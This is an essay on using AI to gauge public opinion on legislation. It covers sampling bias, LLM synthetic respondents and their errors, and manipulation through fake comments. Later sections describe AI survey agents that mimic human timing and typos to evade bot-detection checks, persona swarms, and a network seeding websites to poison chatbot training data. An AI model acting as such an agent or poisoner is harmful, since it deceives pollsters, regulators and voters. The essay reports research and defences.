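A huge sample can mislead. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest received more than two million replies to a postal survey and predicted a landslide for the Republican presidential candidate, but the Democrat, Franklin Roosevelt, won easily. *Non-Representative Surveys* explains that the magazine had written mostly to its readers and to people who owned cars or telephones, groups that leaned Republican.

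Reweighting can sometimes correct such a sample by counting some respondents more than others, so that the sample matches the population. Suppose half of the town's residents are under 45, and 65 per cent of these younger residents support the car ban, compared with 45 per cent of older residents. An online questionnaire gets answers from 400 younger residents and 40 older ones. The raw result is 63 per cent support, because most respondents are younger. If each age group instead counts for half, the result is (65 + 45) / 2 = 55 per cent, which matches actual support in the town.

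Wang, Rothschild and colleagues (2013) did this on a much larger scale. They polled players on Microsoft's Xbox gaming console every day for the last 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Messy Matters' *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* explains that players could say whether they supported Obama or Mitt Romney and answer some questions about themselves. About 93 per cent of respondents were men, and nearly two-thirds were under 30.

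The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 groups, one for each combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Most groups had few respondents or none, so a statistical model estimated each group's support partly from similar groups. To estimate the views of older Democratic women in Ohio, for example, it could use answers from other older women and other Ohio Democrats. The researchers then weighted each estimate by the group's share of the electorate. The adjusted results were similar to those of leading analysts who had combined hundreds of conventional polls.

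This success depends on the assumption that, within each group, the people who answer hold roughly the same views as those who don't. That is plausible for the Xbox poll, since knowing that a man owns a games console probably does little to help predict his vote once his age, party and previous vote are known. It is much less plausible for posts about a bill, because people's opinions of the bill often lead them to post.

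Suppose opponents of the car ban are twice as likely to post as supporters of the same age. Among younger residents, 65 supporters post for every 70 opponents, so 48 per cent of younger people who post favour the ban. Among older people who post, 29 per cent favour it. Weighting the age groups correctly gives 39 per cent support, compared with 38 per cent in the raw data. Reweighting by age removes almost none of the bias, because opponents post more than supporters within each age group.

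The correction would work if the machine had data on the right characteristic. In the earlier example, people with strong views were more likely to post, whichever side they were on. If the authors with strong views, among the 326, counted for 18 per cent of the total and those with mild views for 82 per cent, the result would be exactly 55 per cent. But the machine could not learn from the forum that 18 per cent of residents feel strongly. Somebody would have to ask the people who do not post, and could ask them about the ban at the same time.

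Even ordinary polls can shift because different people answer them. In 2012, polls showed large swings in support after the first televised debate between Obama and Romney. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found that these swings came mostly from changes in who answered rather than changes in voting intentions. Weighting by age, sex and similar traits did not remove the false swings, but adding party, ideology and past vote largely did. A sudden shift in online posts about a bill could likewise mean that one side has become excited or discouraged while hardly anyone has changed their mind.

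In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch apply reweighting to social media and warn that simple totals are severely biased because people often choose a platform for its politics. They propose an extra correction for samples in which people's opinions affect whether they take part. Such corrections require some outside knowledge of the true balance of opinion. Past election results can provide this for political parties, but a new bill has no past results. Party could still be a rough guide if a bill divides people along party lines, but a car ban in a small town might not divide them that way.

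### What online discussion is good for

Online discussion can reveal problems that pollsters did not think to ask about. Suppose a resident writes on the forum that the clinic's one step-free entrance lies inside the area the town would close to cars. The council can check, and if she is right, it can change the boundary. Her comment is useful even if she is not typical of the town and nobody else mentioned the clinic. Self-selection may even help, because the people who post are often those a bill affects most.

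Posts also contain the reasons that a vote or a poll answer leaves out. A language model could collect these from thousands of posts and list each one once, so that repeating an argument would not give it more weight. But a reason's absence from the list would be weak evidence that nobody holds it. Shop workers whose employers oppose the ban, for example, may be careful not to praise it under their own names.

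Online discussion can also give early notice of an issue. Researchers at the University of Bath traced discussions on X about mass deportations from Britain back to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. The idea then spread to right-wing politicians and later entered mainstream debate through Reform UK. The researchers caution against inferring from such data that the posts caused the change. Still, anyone watching X could have noticed the proposal early and commissioned a poll about it. The number of posts would have been a poor measure of public demand, because it mainly reflected how active those accounts were.

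Online posts are an uncertain guide to how strongly people feel. Writing 20 posts takes effort, so someone who does it probably cares about the issue, whereas a poll may record a passing thought and a firm conviction as the same "no". But frequent posting can also reflect free time, enjoyment of arguing or a desire for likes. Silence is ambiguous too, since people may not post because they have no view or because they are afraid to give it. A pollster can ask people directly how much an issue matters to them, including those who never post.

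The town's council could use both sources. A language model could list the problems that residents raise online, and the council could check them, amend the bill and then ask a random sample of residents about the new version. The posts would improve the bill and the survey questions, and the sample would show how many people supported the result. Good samples cost money, though, and a legislature with thousands of bills could afford very few. This is one reason for the interest in synthetic respondents, which are language models that answer as particular people would.

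## Whether a model can predict the opinions of people who were not asked

Researchers have three ways to get a language model to estimate what people would say. They prompt it to answer as one person and repeat this for many people, they ask it for a whole group's distribution of answers, or they train it on some people's real answers and have it predict the missing ones. All three predict other people's opinions, so the model's own view of a bill matters only if it distorts the prediction.

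### Answering as one person

To poll the town this way, a researcher would describe a resident in the prompt, perhaps a 60-year-old woman who owns a shop in the centre and votes conservative, and ask the model whether she supports the car ban. The researcher would do the same for every other resident and count the answers.

Early results were encouraging. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the backgrounds of respondents to the American National Election Studies. The model's simulated answers correlated with the respondents' real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, where the maximum is 1.

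In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's simulated respondents varied less than real people, that small changes to the prompt altered their answers, and that the same prompt gave different results a few months apart. A pollster using these simulations who saw support for a bill fall between spring and summer could not have told whether the public or the software had changed.

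To make a digital twin, researchers give the model a long interview with a real person, or that person's answers to hundreds of questions, instead of a short description. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two early projects. In one, twins of more than 2,000 people matched 72 per cent of their answers to questions the model had not seen. The researchers also divided this figure by how often people gave the same answer twice, which gave 88 per cent. This implies that people repeated about 82 per cent of their answers. The other project built twins of more than 1,000 people from interviews and reached 85 per cent after the same adjustment.

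This is less impressive if a simple guess, such as the most common answer, would have been right nearly as often. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

### Why simulated people agree too much

In the town, 65 per cent of the younger half of residents support the car ban, compared with 45 per cent of the older half. A model that always gives the most likely answer for a resident's age group will predict that all the younger residents support the ban and all the older ones oppose it. These predictions are right for about 60 per cent of residents, which is better than chance, and the predicted total of 50 per cent support is close to the true 55. But the predicted gap between the age groups is 100 points instead of 20, and the predictions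 show no disagreement within either group.

Asking for the distribution avoids this, because the model can reply that 65 per cent of younger residents support the ban. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The paper divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered each question 20 times as a member of each group. In separate requests, it estimated the percentage of each group that would choose each option.

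The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals were in 77 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. Its average error was 0.09, compared with about 0.20 for the simulated individuals, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible error). Often all 20 simulated individuals gave the same answer. They did better only in some cases where nearly everyone in the real group also agreed.

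On a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.09 means the estimate is off by nine percentage points. If opinion in a group is evenly divided, asking 20 randomly chosen members gives an average error of about that size, and asking four gives about 19 points. So a direct estimate was very roughly as accurate as 20 real interviews per group, and an estimate from 20 simulated individuals was about as accurate as four. Even this comparison overstates the model's accuracy, because errors from random interviews largely cancel out when a pollster combines many groups, whereas a model's errors may all be in the same direction.

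Gong and colleagues acknowledge that simulated individuals do have one advantage. A researcher can tell a simulated resident about a new exemption for disabled drivers, repeat the question, and ask why if the answer changes.

The direct estimates of average opinion were most accurate for moderates and got worse towards both ends of the political spectrum, especially the right. Race and gender made little difference. However, the study divided people only into white and non-white, so the average for all minorities could have hidden a large error about one of them.

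The errors of the direct method were also fairly predictable. A statistical model that used only the question, the group and the form of the prompt explained about half of the variation in error on questions it had not seen. A pollster could use such a model to decide which questions to put to real people. The same approach failed completely for simulated individuals. All 84 questions came from one survey, and its results appeared before GPT-4o mini's training data ended, so that data may have included summaries of them.

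### The Brazilian experiment

The third method starts with real answers. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo tested it on the 267 volunteers who compared proposals during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, as an early step towards Hidalgo's plan for software agents that vote for their owners. Gudiño-Rosero describes the experiment in full. The volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of the 67 proposals, or about 33 each. This was only about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 590,000 choices they would have made if everyone had compared every pair.

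The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. Each example described a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, presented two proposals and gave the volunteer's choice. In one, a 26-year-old liberal man in Rio de Janeiro with a master's degree preferred curbing tax evasion to privatising more state companies. The researchers included every pair in both orders, because models tend to pick an option because of its position. Without this training, the models always picked whichever proposal came first.

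The trained models then predicted the choices of the other half of the volunteers from descriptions of the same kind. Meta's LLaMA-2 did best, with 77 per cent right, followed by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with 70 per cent. BERT, a much older and smaller model, did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Party loyalty alone could have produced some of this success. The researchers therefore compared the models with a party-line rule, which predicts that left-wing volunteers always prefer proposals from the programme of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the left-wing candidate, and that conservatives always prefer those of Jair Bolsonaro. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals, the rule predicted the choice 71 per cent of the time, and every model predicted it at least 80 per cent of the time. Across six models and four combinations of the volunteer's politics and the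 chosen proposal's programme, the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 cases. The three exceptions all involved left-wing volunteers who chose a proposal from Bolsonaro's programme. The models also predicted between 65 and 77 per cent of choices between two proposals from the same programme, which the rule cannot predict.

So the models had learned more than party lines. But the party-line rule is a fairly weak baseline because it ignores how popular each proposal is, while the models had learned from more than 130 people who compared the same 67 proposals. A harder test would compare the models with a rule that always picks whichever proposal those people chose more often.

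### From a few volunteers to the whole group

The researchers also tested whether a few people and a model could stand in for all 267. They gave each proposal a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. A proposal that volunteers chose in 30 of 50 comparisons has a win rate of 0.6. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the full group's win rates a smaller sample could explain.

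The choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 per cent of it. The researchers trained a model on those choices and had it predict the choices of about 50 other people from their descriptions. Adding these predictions raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Thirteen people's choices give little information about 67 proposals, so much of the improvement probably came from what the model had already learned from text about which policies people like.

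With 25 per cent of the volunteers, or 67 people, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. The benefit shrinks because the model adds the same amount of information however many people are asked. Suppose its estimates for bills in the town are typically off by 10 points, in either direction. A random sample of 25 residents is typically off by about as much, so the model provides about as much information as 25 respondents. Adding it to a sample of 13 would nearly triple the information, but adding it to a sample of 400 would increase the information by only about 6 per cent.

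The increase from 30 to 75 per cent is impressive, but it does not show how much support each proposal has, which is what a council needs to know. The figure measures how closely two sets of win rates rise and fall together, so it could be 100 per cent even if the predictions exaggerated every gap between popular and unpopular proposals. Win rates also compare proposals only with each other. If residents like nearly everything on a list, a proposal can lose most of its comparisons and still have majority support.

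The "full group" was 267 people who chose to take part online, more of them liberal than conservative, and Gudiño-Rosero states that the data cannot be used to estimate the preferences of Brazilians in general. The 5 per cent sample was drawn at random from these volunteers, so a model trained on it could reproduce the volunteers' views more exactly, including the ways those views differ from other Brazilians'.

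### Who gets the wrong prediction

All six models predicted the choices of liberal volunteers better than those of conservatives and centrists, and the choices of people with a college education better than those of people without one. For these comparisons, the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of people from each group, so the shortage of conservatives among the volunteers does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that educated people wrote more of the text used in the models' earlier training. Another is that the conservatives in this group agreed with one another less.

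Agents can reverse the result of a vote if they predict one side more accurately than the other. Suppose every resident of the town has an agent that votes on the car ban, and the agents vote correctly for 80 per cent of the 450 opponents but only 70 per cent of the 550 supporters. The ban then gets 385 votes from supporters' agents and 90 from opponents' agents that voted wrongly. The total is 475 out of 1,000, so the ban fails although 55 per cent of residents support it. Overall, the agents vote correctly for 74.5 per cent of residents, which is close to the accuracy of the best model in Brazil.

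If errors were equally common on both sides, they would only shrink the majority. With 77 per cent accuracy on each side, the agents would cast about 527 votes for the ban. In a close vote, a model's overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether its errors are more common on one side than the other.

### Nine estimates with the same error

The 2024 US presidential election provides a clear example of models' errors tending in one direction. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used data from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which put the same questions to about a dozen models almost every day of the campaign. One task was to predict the percentage of voters who would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate.

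All nine configurations that gave usable answers overstated her favourability compared with five real polls. The median estimate was about 60 per cent, 10 to 15 points too high, and two versions of GPT-4 gave figures well above 80 per cent. Some configurations could search the web, where current polls were easy to find, but they were not consistently more accurate. For Donald Trump, the errors were mostly smaller, and their direction depended on which poll Parikh and colleagues used for comparison.

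They suggest that the models may have learned from a decade of text about Trump but much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. The text may also have overrepresented communities that liked her, and training that makes models cautious about elections could have affected the answers. The study can't separate these causes. It also had to leave out models that refused to answer, and those might have given different estimates.

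Averaging the nine estimates would not have corrected the error, because they all relied on the same misleading information. Most new bills are more like Harris than Trump, since there is little earlier text about how the public sees them.

### Tests of newer models

These results come from older models. The Brazilian experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, Gong and colleagues used a small model from 2024, and Parikh and colleagues studied models available during that year's election. AI systems have since become much better at many things, including forecasting, so their predictions of opinion might have improved too.

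Tests published in 2026 suggest that serious problems remain. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow method of using GPT-5.4 to generate synthetic respondents from a national population that researchers had rarely studied. The fast method was at least as good and used less computing power, but the paper concludes that people should use either method "only with great caution".

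*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that surveys of digital twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. These are the same two distortions as in the town, where best guesses put every younger resident on one side and every older resident on the other. The errors about Black adults also suggest that Gong and colleagues might have found larger racial differences with finer categories.

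A model can do well on an old survey because the results were in its training data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing sixteen models on 250 questions that pollsters asked between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the models' training had ended.

A future election offers similar protection, because nobody knows the result when the model makes its prediction. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with polling averages from the same day in 14 races. The synthetic data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while the polling averages missed it by 6.4. Verasight runs surveys of real people, so it had a commercial interest in this result, and 14 races are too few to measure the difference precisely. Someone who cannot afford a poll might find an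 error of 8.3 points acceptable. But Senate races are relatively easy to predict because each candidate belongs to a party whose past results in the state are well known, and few bills have a comparable record.

### New and local bills

Predictions are most useful for questions that nobody has polled, but models seem to be least accurate on these. In another Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments with digital twins. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. Larger models and more data did not help. The pattern fits the findings of Gong and colleagues, whose direct estimates appeared to be more accurate on abortion, which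 pollsters have asked Americans about for decades.

An average over many questions can hide this. Suppose a model is off by 2 points on each of nine familiar questions and by 13 points on the car ban. Its average error is 3.1 points, which seems small enough to detect 55 per cent support. But on the car ban, the one question on which the council needs help, the model might predict 42 per cent support when the true figure is 55. The nine good predictions are of little use, because the council could have looked up real polls on those questions.

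The same problem affects any test based on old surveys. Pollsters choose subjects that many people already care about, so past polls include few questions about dull technical bills and hardly any about local ones. A model may pass the test because news articles reported how people felt about those subjects. For the town's bill, it would have to rely on what people elsewhere think about closing streets to cars. This might work if the residents' views are typical, but they may be unusual because the only clinic is in the centre, or because an earlier closure went badly. Adding these facts to the prompt could improve the prediction, though somebody would have to know which facts matter.

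One remedy is to collect some human answers to the new question before relying on a model. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* asks what evidence from the people concerned would justify trusting a synthetic result, and when a researcher should correct or abandon it. For the car ban, the council could ask 100 random residents and compare their answers with the model's estimate. If the two are 20 points apart, something is wrong with the model. If they are close, the estimate can make the poll's result slightly more precise. But a legislature that wanted predictions because it could not afford polls would still need a small poll for every important bill.

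### When people change their minds

If the council exempts disabled drivers, the resident who thought the car ban unfair to her neighbour may come to support it. Her age, education and party won't have changed, so a model that predicts her view from these details will still count her as an opponent. A researcher could add the exemption to the prompt and get a new prediction, but could only check it by asking her.

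Some models don't follow changes in opinion even when they have the chance. During the 2024 campaign, many of the models Parikh and colleagues studied gave identical estimates for days at a time. Those with web access revised their answers more often but made the same kind of error about Harris. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) describes simulating and forecasting how people change over time as an unsolved problem, and notes that language models are weak at learning patterns in time-series data.

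Simulated respondents can also appear to change their minds when nothing has happened. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when real people answered the same survey questions ten days apart, they moved from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1 per cent of cases. When simulated respondents answered twice, those created by existing methods with the model Qwen switched sides in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases. A new way of describing the respondents reduced this to 7.4 per cent. With another model, Gemma, simulated respondents switched less often than real people under nearly every method, and almost never under the new one. Even a realistic rate would not show that the right respondents had switched, or that they had switched for a reason.

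Retraining a model on recent news might let it detect some real changes in opinion. Chu, Andreas and colleagues tested this in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), using BERT and news from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained separate versions of the model for CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and National Public Radio, each on a week of that outlet's articles about the virus. They then turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word. For example, each version had to complete a sentence about closing most businesses with "necessary" or "unnecessary".

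The probabilities that the models gave to such words correlated at 0.46 with the answers of people who relied mainly on the same outlet. Without the news training, the correlation was 0.27. A correlation of 0.46 is modest, and means that the models explained about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. BERT was a small model even then, though, and a current one might do better. The predictions were most accurate where many people were following the news closely. This is a drawback for judging bills, since most people don't follow most bills. The news also wouldn't show that a resident had changed her mind after talking to her neighbour.

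The Pew Research Center has experimented with AI estimates but does not report them as polls. It accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but considers asking real people a core principle of polling. A council that wants to save money could still use a model to choose which bills to poll, such as those where the model predicts a close result or where its past errors have been large. If the council then amended one of those bills, it would have to ask residents again.

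## Whether the input can be protected from manipulation

Using a machine to judge a bill by people's opinions gives some people a reason to fake those opinions, which hardly anyone has when the opinions affect nothing. Suppose a ban on cars in the town centre would put a car park owner there out of business. Of the 326 residents who posted on the forum about the ban, 166 were for it and 160 against. If the machine counts each author once, the owner could turn the majority against the ban by inventing seven opponents, and the ban's supporters could invent authors just as easily.

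The owner could add to the opposition by making up residents, putting real residents' names on comments without asking them, or paying a firm to find residents who dislike the ban and help them write. A check against the electoral roll would catch the made-up residents but not the borrowed names, which belong to real people. Somebody would have to ask those people whether they sent the comments. Asking would not detect the residents recruited by the firm, who would truthfully say that they did.

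Paying for a campaign is not dishonest in itself. Unions, churches and charities organise letters from people who mean what they sign, although these letters over-represent one side, as self-selected data usually does. A campaign becomes astroturfing when its organisers hide their part in it to make it look like spontaneous public opinion.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

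Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC on net neutrality, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' contact details for marketing. They were supposed to recruit supporters by offering rewards, including gift cards and an e-book of chicken recipes (Tech Policy Press, *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come*). But nearly all of them "simply fabricated consumers' responses", according to the Attorney General's report (quoted in Common Dreams, 2021). The comments used real people's names without their knowledge or consent (Law & Crime, *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*), and one company copied its names from a data breach.

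The industry had therefore paid to recruit commenters and received names used without consent. According to its internal documents, the aim was "volume and intellectual cover" for the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law, although the organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more suppliers later agreed to pay $615,000. Together these penalties exceed the cost of the campaign, but they were imposed on the suppliers, not on the companies that wanted the repeal.

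Even more fake comments supported net neutrality, about 9.3 million compared with 8.5 million against it. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and investigators could not identify the source of the other 1.6 million. The fakes on the two sides nearly cancelled out, but only by luck. If all of them had been on one side, they would have outnumbered the real comments by about four to one.

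The FCC repealed the rules, but it is unclear whether the fake comments contributed. The word "cover" suggests that the organisers expected Pai to want the repeal anyway.

Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment totals on regulations.gov, where many US agencies collect public comments, without writing fake comments. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that a person who attached a file could state how many people it represented, and the site added any number up to 999,999 to the total. When they tried this on one proposal, its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants that had received about 164,000. An AI that used these totals to measure public interest would have learned from whatever numbers people typed in. The agency that runs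 the site has since removed the question.

### The Southern California gas appliance rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, rejected two rules by 7 votes to 5. The rules would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising targets for sales of electric ones. The agency expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten.

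The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times established this from public records in an investigation that GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick and took credit for the campaign, but did not say who paid for it. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules, though this does not show that the gas company paid for the campaign.

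Some of the messages looked odd to the agency's staff. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Only five replied. Two said they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about the one in their name.

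If those five were a random sample of everyone named, the share who had never written could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably were not a random sample, since someone startled to hear about a letter in her name may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending it. The agency said it could not draw a definite conclusion about the whole batch, which seems right. Still, the three denials suggest that some names were used without consent, unless those people had forgotten or had not understood what they were agreeing to.

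CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, but confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4 per cent of them responded, and many of the comments may have come from real opponents. For measuring opinion, whether the named person agreed to send a comment matters more than whether AI wrote it. A resident who has a chatbot write her letter still opposes the rule, but a letter sent under her name without her consent is not evidence of her opinion, even if a person typed it.

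Nobody knows whether the comments changed the result. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said they made a "massive difference", but he had a commercial reason to say so. The board also faced other pressure: a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action, Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs. The rules would have passed if two of the seven board members who voted against them had switched, so even a small influence could have decided the vote.

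A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area opposed rules that would phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 letters to the regulator came from a software company working for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning, but the council would not say what the money was for. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments in their names. The regulator's staff recommended a year's delay, but the board voted in November 2026 to move forward, according to Sierra Club's *Bay Area Air District moves forward with nation’s strongest water heater standards* (2026). By then the press had exposed the letters, and Sierra Club, which supported the rules in both regions, had publicised a request by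 22 state and local officials for an investigation (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

### AI agents in online polls

Fake people can enter online polls as well as comment files, because many polls recruit from panels that people join for small payments. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys by itself. A program first gives the agent an age, sex, education, income, home state and party. For each question, a language model chooses an answer that fits this description and the agent's earlier answers. The agent then waits as long as a person would need to read the question before moving the mouse and typing, with occasional spelling mistakes.

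Survey companies try to catch bots and careless people with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. The agent failed 10 of 6,000 such trials. Other tests use tasks that a language model can do and most people can't, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing a program in an old computer language. The agent declined these tasks 97.7 per cent of the time, which let it pass as human.

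Westwood then added an instruction to favour one party. When that party was the Republicans, the share of simulated respondents who preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38 to 97 per cent. The parties they claimed to belong to hardly changed, so reweighting the sample by party would not have removed the bias.

A few such answers can reverse a close poll. Westwood took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents each on average, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. A one-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 16, so 17 fake answers for the other candidate reverse it. Larger majorities take more fake answers to reverse. If 400 residents of the town answered a poll and 220 supported the car ban, it would take 41 fake opponents to produce a majority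 against it.

Westwood showed that such an attack is possible, but did not show that anyone has carried it out. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a well-run panel. They argue that an agent in such a panel would have to build a believable history while the company monitored its device and its behaviour across many surveys. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply.

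Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific paid for. The study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and that outsiders could not test its detection tool.

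*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five tests that many agents but very few people failed. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent at Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers. Some of these failures may have come from people who pasted in text rather than from agents. So in late 2026 the risk depended heavily on where a pollster found respondents.

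Zhang and colleagues also asked experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught every agent whose designer had not seen the tests. One designer, who knew the tests and could practise against them, built an agent that they never caught. It cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid people $1, so Zhang and colleagues consider it useless for making money. The car park's owner, however, would not be trying to profit from the survey payment. At that price, 41 fake answers would cost him about $255, though he would also have to get 41 accounts into the panel.

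Detection therefore works best when the tests are secret and change often. Secrecy is a problem for a system that judges laws, because a resident whose answer it discards will want to know why. If 2.4 per cent of the town's real residents failed the tests, the system would wrongly discard 24 of their 1,000 answers. Publishing the tests would let those residents challenge the decision, but it would also show attackers what to avoid.

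### Networks of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger operation, in which a swarm of AI-controlled accounts works towards a shared goal with little human supervision. The accounts keep stable identities and memories, vary what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. Older bot networks could often be detected because they posted the same text at the same time, which a swarm could avoid.

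Forty such accounts might spend a year on the town's forum posing as a nurse, a retired bus driver and other residents, chatting about football and bin collections. When the car ban came up, each would mention a different mild doubt. Real residents might conclude that most of their neighbours opposed the ban. Some would change their minds, and some supporters would stop posting, as Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence predicts. Even a poll of only verified residents would then record opinions that the fake accounts had helped form. Schroeder and colleagues add that swarms make people's judgements less independent, which would make the residents' views weaker evidence about the ban.

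Language models have already changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network known as Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train models on it. If a council asks a chatbot for its own verdict on a bill, a campaign could use this tactic to try to influence the chatbot without persuading any residents.

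The false consensus is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say that one person could run thousands of coordinated personas and that these could shift public opinion, but they present the harms as conditional. Some evidence suggests that large effects are unlikely. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people ran that operation by hand and that AI removes limits on cost and speed. More messages might still persuade few people, particularly if users learn to distrust strangers online.

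A filter for coordinated accounts can also remove posts by real people. When a real protest spreads quickly, many people post similar things within hours, much as a swarm of coordinated accounts might. Discarding these bursts could silence residents when they have the most to say.

### Text that sways a drafting model

When a model drafts a group's statement, as in the Habermas Machine, a participant may try to influence the model instead of the other participants. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attempts with data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. Participants' text could sway the drafted statement by making some views more prominent or suppressing others. The effect depended on how opinion was divided and on the text's rhetoric. Defences that screened contributions and recorded each person's position in a structured form reduced the effect, along with further training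 of the model.

A system that accepts only a yes or no from each person avoids this weakness, but it doesn't collect people's reasons. If participants can propose options, someone can still try to gain an advantage by submitting near-copies of the same option.

### Checking who people are

An identity check works well against made-up residents. It works against the use of real people's names without their consent only if the person named takes part, for example by clicking a confirmation link that the council emails when a comment arrives. Asking people immediately would probably get more replies than the 5 out of 172 in Southern California, but a campaign could supply email addresses it controls and confirm the comments itself. Identity checks would not, and should not, remove comments from real people recruited by a firm.

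Identity checks can also harm honest participants. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks endanger privacy, and that criminals can take over verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely, and so may the town's shop workers if their employers oppose the ban. One compromise is for an outside body to confirm that each account belongs to a different resident without revealing which one, but residents would have to trust that body to keep its records safe.

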